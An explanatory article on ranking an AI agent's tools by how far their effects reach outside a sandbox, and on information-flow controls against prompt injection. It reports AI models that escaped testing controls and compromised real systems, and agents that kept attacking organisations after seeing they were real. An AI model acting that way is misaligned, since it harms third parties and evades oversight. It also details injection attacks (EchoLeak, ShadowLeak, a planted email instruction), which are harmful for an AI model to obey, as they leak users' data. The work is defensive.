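# Ranking an AI agent's tools by how far and how fast their effects spread

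## What a sandbox stops and what tools let through

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until the task is complete. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read from or act on something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a bank account. Because models make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can touch. A useful agent is never completely isolated. For example, an assistant that can send email affects the people who receive it, no matter where the assistant runs.

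An external effect is a change to something outside the sandbox that belongs to someone else or that someone else sees. It can reach a single colleague, or thousands of strangers before anyone notices. The people who run an agent can rank its tools by how far and how fast their effects spread to decide where to put approvals, limits and monitoring first.

An office assistant, for example, might have six tools, which let it fetch web pages, send email, post to a team chat, submit web forms, run code and pay invoices. This is an ordinary set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists managing email and calendars, writing code and shopping among the things agents already do. Researchers build similar assistants for experiments, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains models on one with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks.

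### One call, from request to effect

Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell a supplier that Thursday's delivery must move to Friday. The application that hosts the agent sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and input format. The model replies with a block of structured text containing the name of the email tool, the supplier's address, a subject line and a message. No email has been sent yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary software reads the block, logs in to the mail service and sends the message. The mail service delivers it, and somebody at the supplier reads it and rebooks a van. Meanwhile, the software passes a short result back to the model, perhaps just "sent", and the model either requests another tool or writes its final answer.

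A check, a delay or a human approval can go between the model's request and the sending of the message. Once the mail service has accepted the message, the host can do very little. The agent also gets back only "sent", with nothing about the van, so it may take its next step without knowing what the last one set off.

A customer's application cannot always check a tool call before it runs, because some model providers run certain tools on their own servers. Anthropic's include web search, page fetching and code execution, and several of these calls can run in a row before the application receives any response. The customer decides beforehand whether to turn the tool on, but has less opportunity to inspect each call.

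Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common open standard for connecting them. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software requests the list of tools and then calls them by name. The MCP specification allows the list to change over time and to depend on the credentials sent with the request. An agent can therefore have different tools next month, or under another employee's login, even if nobody has rewritten it, so any ranking of its tools needs to state the date and account it applies to.

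### What the sandbox confines

NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a controlled environment that keeps software from accessing any system resources "except those for which the software is authorized", and an agent's tools fall under that exception.

In practice, a sandbox restricts access to files and network connections. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its programming agent, commands can read and write in the current working folder but cannot modify files outside it. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that limits which internet domains a process can contact. These restrictions greatly limit the effects of the office assistant's code tool. A botched deletion stays in one folder, and a program that the agent writes can contact only permitted domains.

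A sandbox does almost nothing to limit the effects of an email tool. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, divides an agent's environment into the local machine, with its files and running processes, and the state of external network services. Sandboxing confines the execution of local tools, but a sent email is part of the external state, so the recipient will still have the message after the operator wipes the sandbox.

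The boundary may also cover less than its name suggests. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, while its file tools and any connected MCP servers run directly on the host machine. Anthropic recommends putting the whole process inside a container or virtual machine where all of these need confinement, but adds that any arrangement which allows outgoing network traffic can still leak data the agent can read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the general condition: a sandbox is effective only if all relevant effects pass through it, and an unsandboxed helper tool or an unfiltered channel is enough to defeat it. (A channel is a kind of route by which a tool call reaches other people or systems, such as email or payments.)

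Closing every channel would stop the office assistant from sending the emails it drafts and the payments it prepares. That would be safe, but the assistant could no longer do the job it was installed for.

### Breaking out and being let out

An agent's effects can get past a sandbox when the agent breaks out or when the operator gives it a tool that acts outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a breakout in July 2026, in which OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity testing circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

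A ranking of tools covers the damage an agent can do through access it has been given, without any barrier failing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says the institute's own case that month was not a sandbox escape, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart because operators can be wrong about what they have permitted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them Claude, the company's model, gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing. For ranking, a permitted route therefore has to mean whatever the configuration lets through,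 regardless of what the operator believes it allows.

Operators need stronger isolation and faster repair of software flaws to prevent breakouts. To limit harm through permitted tools, they need to choose which tools to grant, whom each tool can reach and how often the agent may use it. A ranking helps with those choices, but it depends on the sandbox holding, because an agent that can break out is no longer limited to what its tools can affect.

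### Attack, error and recklessness

Someone can trick an agent into misusing a permitted tool. In a prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the system to approve the application. The model may obey that line because the user's request and the CV both reach it as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from material to read.

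The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and argues that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of injection instead of counting on a fix. Attackers already use injection outside demonstrations. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the people who open them and their AI assistants. The office assistant is exposed to injection every time it fetches a page from the open web.

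AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) cites mistakes by working agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent can also recklessly continue its assigned task despite signs that it should stop. In four of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, an older Claude model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

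Error and recklessness are hard to tell apart, even with a full transcript. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), the company instead judged the behaviour misaligned and said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If a model's developer needs weeks to settle why it acted as it did, an operator setting permissions beforehand cannot be expected to know which kind of failure to expect.

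A usable ranking therefore has to measure the most that a tool allows, so that it holds for all three causes. With the email tool, an attacker might use hidden text to get a confidential file sent to an address they choose. The agent might also send the file to the wrong Maria in the contact list by mistake, or write to every supplier in the database because it is bent on finishing its task. The same mail service carries all these messages at the same speed, and none is easier to recall than the others. A ranking based on how people normally use the tool (a few messages a day, to known contacts) would hold for most ordinary errors but fail for the other two cases.

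Causes still affect how likely harm is. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to meet injected instructions if it browses the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has the tools to do so. Likewise, an agent's tendency towards misaligned behaviour comes from its model and can lead to harmful actions only if its tools allow them.

### Which tools agents have

Stein's survey, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the largest count of agent tools so far. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected them from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by what they do. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools such as calculators and planning aids analyse it, and action tools directly modify something outside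 the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The classes come from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts.

Fourteen people each checked the model's sorting of 100 tools and agreed with it 81% of the time. A separate check covered whether tools were narrow-purpose, meaning they work in one constrained setting, or general-purpose, meaning they can produce the effects of many other tools, as a browser or a command line can. Agreement on that distinction was 72%, only modestly better than chance, so the figures on general-purpose tools are less certain.

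Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools drove much of the change, especially those that operate a browser or a whole computer. They make up only about 14% of published tools, but their share of use grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of that use involved servers that can act, not just read. Stein notes that this makes permissions harder to set, because a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser may download a file the user needs or a piece of malware. The office assistant's code tool poses the same difficulty. With an open network connection, it could send email or submit forms by itself, even if the operator had restricted the tools dedicated to those tasks.

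These figures measure use by downloads, which show that somebody installed a server, not that an agent ever called a tool on it. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Each download of a server with nine reading tools and one deleting tool therefore adds nine reading uses and one deleting use, even if no agent ever deletes anything. The counts leave out remotely hosted servers and private company tools, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads, while tools for office and administrative occupations account for about 1%. The survey is good evidence that tools able to act, including very broad ones, are now common, but it doesn't measure how many calls an office assistant makes in an hour or what share of those calls is irreversible.

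Nor do its classes yield an order. Applied to the office assistant, they come out as follows.

| Tool | What it touches outside the sandbox | Class in the survey's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch pages | The website that receives the request | Perception, general-purpose |
| Send email | Any recipient's mailbox | Action, narrow-purpose |
| Post to team chat | Everyone in the channel | Action, narrow-purpose |
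| Submit web forms | Whoever runs the site behind the form | Action, general-purpose |
| Run code | Whatever the network settings allow | Action, general-purpose |
| Pay invoices | The payee and the company's account | Action, narrow-purpose |

Five of the six are action tools, a class that includes both a chat post to four colleagues and a payment to the wrong account. Stein suggests that later work might separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequences.

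Tool labels are not a reliable guide to a tool's effects either. On its project blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool, including whether the tool only reads and whether its changes are destructive or only additive. Many servers attach none, and an untrustworthy server can attach false ones. Even a label written in good faith depends on which effects its author considers. A developer could fairly mark sending an email as additive, since it only adds a message to the mailbox. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classes it as destructive, along with deletions and payments, because the recipients have already read it.

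## Listing every way an agent's actions can get out

A tool's class and label do not show where its effects go, so the operator has to work that out for each tool before ranking any of them. The operator writes down four things per tool:

1. what it can change outside the sandbox
2. who can see the change
3. which credentials it carries, meaning the passwords, keys and other logins that let it into other systems
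4. which other tools' effects it can reproduce

The office assistant's email tool, for example, can send a message with attachments to any mailbox. The recipients can read it, and so can anyone they forward it to. The tool uses the user's mail login, so its messages arrive under the user's name. Like the chat tool, it can also post to the team's chat if the chat service accepts posts by email, as many do. Each entry covers the most a tool can do under its current settings.

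Gaps in the list become gaps in the controls, because operators cannot put a check on an exit they do not know about.

### Why the list goes by effect

Listing the tools by name and marking the dangerous ones is quicker, but it can miss dangerous actions. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined an equivalent method in a trading application whose AI component must never place an order. The application's existing safety test searched the component's source code for forbidden function names. One of those names occurred nowhere in the application, and the functions that placed and sold orders were not on any list. Takashita then planted eight holes, such as a call to the order function under a different name. The name search caught two, while a check that followed every chain of function calls from the program's entry points to a dangerous operation caught all eight.

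Takashita wrote the application, the check and the holes, so the score demonstrates the check but isn't a fair test of it. The check did worse on a second program, which had 38 exposed functions. It found only 3 of the 11 that could reach a dangerous operation, and Takashita had to fix two blind spots before it found the rest. A list organized by effect can have gaps too, so an operator should expect the first draft to be incomplete.

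Takashita's ten kinds of effect, drawn up for a coding agent, are a useful checklist to start from:

- writing a file in the sandbox
- starting a process
- reaching the network
- changing a code repository
- changing an external service
- publishing something
- reaching a person
- starting another agent
- acting at a future time
- reading stored secrets

The list for an AI office assistant needs a separate line for moving money, which would otherwise be grouped with calendar edits under "changing an external service". Future actions are easy to forget, because an agent that looks idle on Friday may have scheduled an email for Monday. Grouping actions by effect also shows which ones can replace each other. For instance, an agent whose email is blocked can still send text to a person in a calendar invitation.

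### Reading tools that send

To fetch a web page, software has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it. The address can contain other text, which whoever runs the server can keep. Similarly, a search sends the query to the search company, and loading an image sends a request to the server that stores it. A tool meant only for reading can therefore be an egress tool, which is any tool whose call sends data to someone outside.

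The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. The flaw let an outsider with no login obtain data from Copilot, even if the user clicked on nothing and nobody had asked Copilot to send anything. Aim Labs, whose researchers found the flaw, explains in *EchoLeak* that anything in the model's context could leak, including the whole chat history, any files Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft account, and the names of the user and the organisation.

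Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the exit existed, but not that criminals used it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

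The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to write reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, it could send sensitive data from the inbox to an outside website. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. An operator who relies on the employer's own logs to find out who can see an effect will miss leaks like this.

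*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives another example of relying on a list of command names. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it allowed a common network-testing command without approval, even though that command could send data out as well as read information.

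In the office assistant's list, the entry for fetching pages must therefore name whoever runs the sites the assistant can visit, which could be anyone if it has access to the open web.

### Tools that do the work of others

An agent may still be able to send email after its email tool is removed, because general-purpose tools such as the code tool can send it too. In a single session of one commercial coding agent, Takashita found that the command line alone reached five of ten kinds of effect, and that only missing credentials kept it from reaching the other five.

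Credentials have their own entry because they change what a tool can do. With an open network connection, the office assistant's code tool can fetch pages and submit forms without a login, but it needs the user's mail password to send email as the user and bank access to pay an invoice. If either credential is in a file the code can read, the tool can use it, regardless of whom it was meant for. The same applies to the web-form tool, since mail services, chat services and banks all have websites. It can fill in a contact form without saved logins, and it may be able to make payments if the browser is already signed in to the user's bank.

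Narrow tools also overlap, but to a lesser extent. A bank transfer usually has a reference field, so a payment tool can send a stranger a line of text.

### Tools that arrive after the list is made

An agent may gain tools while it is working. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) puts a time limit on a server's list of tools, after which the client should treat the list as out of date. Clients receive notices of changes only if they ask for them. An agent's software can therefore keep using an old list, and so can a person who copied the list into a spreadsheet.

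The coding agent in Takashita's session had 143 tools, but it could see only 43 at the start and had to search for the other 100. A list of tool names made at the start would have left out 70% of the tools. But the 43 visible tools covered all ten kinds of effect, so a list of effects would have been complete. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions. Another agent might well start with no tool that can move money and load one later in its session.

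A tool's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that clients have no built-in way to verify that a tool hasn't changed since someone approved it. It recommends pinning each server to an audited version. Operators can add their own rule to refuse any new or changed tool until it has its four entries.

### The protocol's hints

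Tool authors can declare some of this through MCP's four hints. Besides the read-only and destructive hints, the idempotent hint indicates whether repeating the same call is safe, and the open-world hint indicates whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the author declares nothing, all four hints default to the worst case, so the tool is treated as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders.

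Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints for 98,291 tools from public remote servers in July 2026 to see how tool authors use them. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools and had filled in every hint on each. Without that publisher, the share falls to 53%.

Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. The census did not examine how the tools behave, so we can't tell from it whether few tools are destructive or few developers declare that they are. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code in a sample of 1,000 repositories, counting a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimates that 70% of such tools have neither a destructive hint nor any confirmation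 step of their own. The margin is wide, from 43% to 88%, but even the low end suggests that under-reporting is common.

Even an accurate warning often has no effect. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to a tool call in 41 open-source host programs, the applications and toolkits that run the model and pass on its calls. In 39 of them, a hint marking the tool as destructive changed nothing.

The read-only hint can do more harm, because some hosts relax their checks for tools that carry it. Yao and colleagues found that the code editor VS Code, which normally asks the user before a tool runs, does not ask for tools marked read-only. A tool that fetches web pages can be accurately marked read-only and still send data out without anyone approving it. The open-world hint would apply to the same tool, but it would apply equally to email, web forms and payments. According to Model Context Protocol,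 "external" may also differ in meaning between servers, with one using it for anything outside the company's network and another for anything outside the local machine.

The cautious defaults are more useful than the hints. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that, in 60.7% of pairings, the tool could run without a person's approval. If every application asked for approval before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools whose developers marked them as safe. Users would be interrupted more often, since the share of harmless tools that trigger a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This is much less of a burden for someone making a list, because they answer each question only once. They can accept a hint that makes a tool look more dangerous, but should check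 any hint that makes it look safer.

### NIST's table of access and trust

NIST's workshop report classifies tools by what they may do and where they do it, and gives an example of an agent system for each combination.

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering from a store of documents | Using one application through its own interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
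| Untrusted environment | Deep research | Browser use | Use of a whole computer |

Unlike the read-only hint, the table separates reading a company's own documents from reading the open internet. It also has a middle column for tools that can write only within limits, and most office tools belong there.

The NIST table covers permissions and surroundings but not recipients, which is a weakness for this purpose. Deep research is in the read-only column, yet the ShadowLeak attack got data out of that kind of system. For the office assistant, posting to the team chat and paying an invoice would probably both count as constrained writing in a trusted environment, although only the payment moves money to another company. NIST offers the table as a starting point and invites others to add finer grades of write permission and trust. It also warns that access patterns may depend on how a developer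 implements the tool, so an operator cannot copy a tool's position in the table from another company's assessment.

### Descriptions that leave effects out

Whoever fills in the four entries will usually start with the tool's written description. In the Brown University paper *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that descriptions may be outdated, vague or misleading. Their example is a tool whose description mentions only that it writes content to a file, but whose code also reports each use over the network, including the size of the content. That may be harmless for an open-source project but a leak for a company with secret code. The team added the hidden reporting to a real tool themselves, to imitate a recent leak, so the example does not show how common the problem is.

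Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. It found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. On 400 real examples that people had verified, the checker was right about 97% of the time.

The most common mismatch was an overstated description of what the code could do, which wastes the agent's time but sends nothing anywhere. About a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly one tool in forty overall, were undeclared side effects. These included sending data elsewhere, changing stored settings and using a lot of computing resources. One tool was described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an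 order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking. A further 11% of the tools had no description.

Adam and colleagues propose identifying a tool's effects from its code instead. Their program finds each place where a tool accesses files or the network and writes a short summary for the agent's software to check. In three test scenarios, this analysis blocked every unwanted action but also some legitimate ones, because the code alone does not show which file a tool will be asked to write. They solved this by adding small sandboxes that check each action as it happens. Someone making a list does not need the sandboxes, since the list should include everything a tool might do.

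The method needs the tool's code, which the owners of commercial and remote tools may not share. The prototype handles only code written in Rust and cannot analyze the shell commands, databases and web services that a tool calls. If the code is unavailable, the operator can use the protocol's defaults and assume that the tool changes things and reaches outsiders.

### The office assistant's list

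The entries depend on settings, so suppose the assistant can email any address and pay any payee. Suppose also that two outside contractors belong to the team chat, the web-form tool has no saved logins, and the code tool can contact a short list of permitted sites.

| Tool | What it can change | Who can see it | Credentials | Other tools' effects it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch pages | Usually nothing, but each request delivers data | Whoever runs the site | None | Web forms, on sites where opening a link is enough to submit something |
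| Send email | Any mailbox | Recipients and anyone they forward it to | The user's mail login | Team chat, if it accepts posts by email |
| Post to team chat | The channel's history | All members, including the contractors | The assistant's chat account | Email, for members who get posts as email notifications |
| Submit web forms | Bookings, orders and posts on any site | The site's operator, and the public if the site publishes the entry | None saved | Fetching pages; email, through contact forms |
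| Run code | Files in its folder and anything the permitted sites accept | Operators of those sites, and the public if a site publishes | Any key in a file it can read | Fetching pages and web forms on permitted sites; email, chat and payments if it finds the logins and the sites allow it |
| Pay invoices | The company's balance and the payee's | The payee, both banks and the finance staff | Authority to pay from the company account | A one-line message, through the payment reference |

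The operator then turns the table round, so that each line is an effect and the tools are the ways to cause it.

| Effect | Tools that can cause it |
|---|---|
| Data reaches an outside server | Fetch pages, submit web forms, run code |
| A message reaches a colleague | Send email, post to team chat |
| A message reaches an outsider | Send email, post to team chat, submit web forms, run code, pay invoices |
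| Something becomes public | Submit web forms, run code |
| Money leaves the company | Pay invoices; submit web forms or run code, if either obtains payment details |
| A record on an outside system changes | Submit web forms, run code, and sometimes fetch pages |
| Something happens later | Send email or pay invoices, if the service allows scheduling; run code |
| Another agent acts | Send email, post to team chat or submit web forms, if an agent reads what arrives |

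The list doesn't show whether a confidential file can reach any of these exits. Developers handle that separately, by labelling data for secrecy and trust. Removing the email tool, which is probably the first restriction a manager would think of, closes one of the five routes to an outsider.

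## Tracing which data and instructions can reach each tool

Developers use information-flow control to determine whether a confidential file can reach one of the listed exits and whether a stranger's text can cause it to be sent. They label data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and software checks the labels before each action.

Ordinary permissions are not enough because they cover one step at a time. An office assistant may have permission to read the salary file and to send email, so it breaks no rule when it emails the salaries to a supplier.

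### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described the same gap in the computers of the time. Most access controls governed who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. Denning proposed giving every file, variable and user a security class, now usually called a label, and ordering the labels to determine where information may move. In a military system, for example, information may move from "unclassified" to "secret" but not back.

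When a program combines data, the result takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as the label of each source. A report that combines medical and financial records may therefore go only into files cleared for both. This label is called the join of the source labels and is written with the symbol ⊔, so if z comes from x and y, then label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y). The lattice in Denning's title is an ordered set of labels in which any two labels have a join.

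Denning's examples are about secrecy, but labels can also record trustworthiness, which security researchers call integrity. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where secrecy keeps employees from finding out the boss's salary and integrity keeps them from changing their own. For integrity, "untrusted" is the more restrictive label because untrusted data should influence fewer actions, so a paragraph that mixes a colleague's figures with text from an unknown website is untrusted.

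Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents. Their secrecy label is a list of the people who may read something. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document, that B, C and D may read another, and that an agent writes a summary of both. Only people on both lists may receive the summary:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If A may read only the first of two documents and D only the second, neither may see a summary that could contain parts of both. Trust can be tracked in a similar way with lists of possible authors, except that the lists are combined. If A, B and C could have edited one document and B, C and D the other, any of the four could have influenced the summary. In practice, Costa and colleagues mostly use two values, trusted and untrusted.

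An agent's software cannot easily tell which parts of the model's context (all the input the model currently has) influenced a particular sentence in its output. The safe default is to give all the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. A single untrusted email then makes all later output untrusted, even if the email had no effect on it.

### Two rules for a tool call

Costa and colleagues set out two policies, which software outside the model checks just before a tool runs:

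1. A consequential call, meaning one that changes something that matters, may go ahead only if the model decided on it in a trusted context.
2. Data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, everyone in R must also be in S.

The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. An attacker may still get the agent to send a message, but only to people who were already allowed to read its contents. For tools that send data, an operator can require each call to satisfy both rules or either one. If either is enough, the agent can send a confidential file to an outsider as long as its context contains nothing untrusted, on the assumption that the user intended this.

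The researchers' own example is a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the operator accepts either rule for sending, the labels change as follows:

1. The user's request arrives. It counts as trusted, and by default it has no limit on who may read it.
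2. The agent calls the tool that reads the mailbox. This call changes nothing that matters, so it runs.
3. The emails come back with labels. Each one lists its sender and recipients as permitted readers, and the attacker's email is untrusted.
4. The emails enter the context, which becomes untrusted. Its permitted readers shrink to the people who were on every email, which may be the user alone.
5. The model obeys the injected instruction and requests an email to the outside address.
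6. The policy check finds that the context is untrusted and that the recipient is not a permitted reader. It refuses the call.

The check compared labels, so it didn't depend on detecting the attack. The same labels always give the same result, whereas a filter that searches for suspicious text will miss some of it.

The check may also stop the agent from emailing the real summary to the manager, because the context is still untrusted. Unless the manager was on every one of those emails, the software refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

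### Hiding text from the model that plans

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces these refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns something that would lower the context's trust level, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, or to a second model that has no tools and can only answer a question about the text.

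In the email task, the agent fetches the emails into one variable, has the second model write a summary into another, and sends the summary to the manager. The call is allowed because the planning model chose the tool and the recipient without reading anything untrusted. An attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty, but cannot change who receives it.

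Some tasks require the agent to know what the text says. For example, an agent told to book a meeting if an email asks for one must find out whether any email does. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot contain an injected instruction. The answer is still untrusted, but an operator may decide that it is an acceptable basis for a calendar entry.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out injected tasks 152 times. With the checks on, none of the types of agent they tested carried out any, after the researchers excluded runs that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks alone were therefore enough for security, and the hidden variables recovered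 some of the user tasks lost to the checks. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed without attacks.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and hiding text raised it to 50%. Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leak. The checks therefore didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate there, and GPT-4o's poor handling of variables limited FIDES. The losses in banking were mostly intended, since many of its tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment, which the first rule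 is designed to prevent.

These are early results on models that are now old. Even moving from GPT-4o to o1, a reasoning model of the same generation, raised FIDES's completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68% and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 to 16 percentage points. The absence of successful attacks should hold up better, since the checks do not depend on the model's judgement. They do depend on the labels, though, and the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, which is an advantage no company has.

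### Counting the approvals a person must give

Judged by completion rates, information-flow control seems to make an agent much less useful, because the comparison is with an agent that acts without asking anyone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that real agents often need a person's approval for each consequential action. Labels can remove many of those interruptions, since software can allow a call that satisfies the policy.

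They therefore count the approvals a person must give, which is the number of calls that fail the policy check in the tasks an agent completes. They also measure the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. The main difference is that Prudentia is given the policy that applies to each tool and the label of its own context. It must also justify opening a hidden variable before it does so.

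Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing a consequential call. If the agent simply reads the email, it must get ten approvals. If the user vouches for the email first, the context stays trusted and all ten calls can run after that one decision. The single decision is riskier than any of the ten it replaces, because an instruction the user overlooked in the email would also count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues did not extend this shortcut to secrecy, because whether it is right to reveal something depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia therefore asks separately about each call that could reveal secret information.

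On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24% for the ordinary agent, 36% with labels, 50% for FIDES and 59% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and FIDES needed 37, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

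Prudentia did even better on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use a web browser. It needed no approvals and no attack diverted it, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written.

The approval counts are probably lower than they would be in real use. They leave out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy refused, and a person would have had to answer some of those requests. The counts are also based on the assumption that the person always decides correctly, but in practice people approving actions make mistakes.

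### Agents that remember

Labels are of little use if they disappear when a session ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. The request is genuine, but the agent may follow it perfectly and still pay the attacker.

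SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when the agent reuses the result, so Monday's account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. The planning model sees only a description of what is in storage. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the software rejects the whole plan if any step would break the rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also checks code before it runs, by having agents write it in a language that rejects programs whose data types break a policy.

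With SPA's label checks on, none of AgentDojo's 949 attack runs succeeded, and 0.2% succeeded in a version that spreads each task over several requests. Without the checks, the rates were still only 0.4% and 0.3%, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks only weakly test for delayed harm of the Monday-to-Tuesday kind. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much security the stored labels add.

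The effect on task completion is much clearer. Turning on the label checks lowered completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer ones, mainly because the software rejected plans that used outside data in important actions. For example, a strict policy will never allow an invoice payment if the account number comes from the invoice itself. An operator could have the payment tool take the number from the company's own supplier records, or let a person confirm it.

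### Command lines

A policy check can identify an email's recipient before the email is sent. It cannot reliably determine in advance which files and websites a typed command will access, because the command may start other programs. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which sites it contacts. It then adds the labels of those files and sites to the command's own.

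Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows or a person approves. It checks a network request before sending it, because nobody can take back information that a server has received. It treats requests that only read a page as sending information too. Labels stay attached to files, so a script downloaded from an untrusted site is still labeled untrusted a week later.

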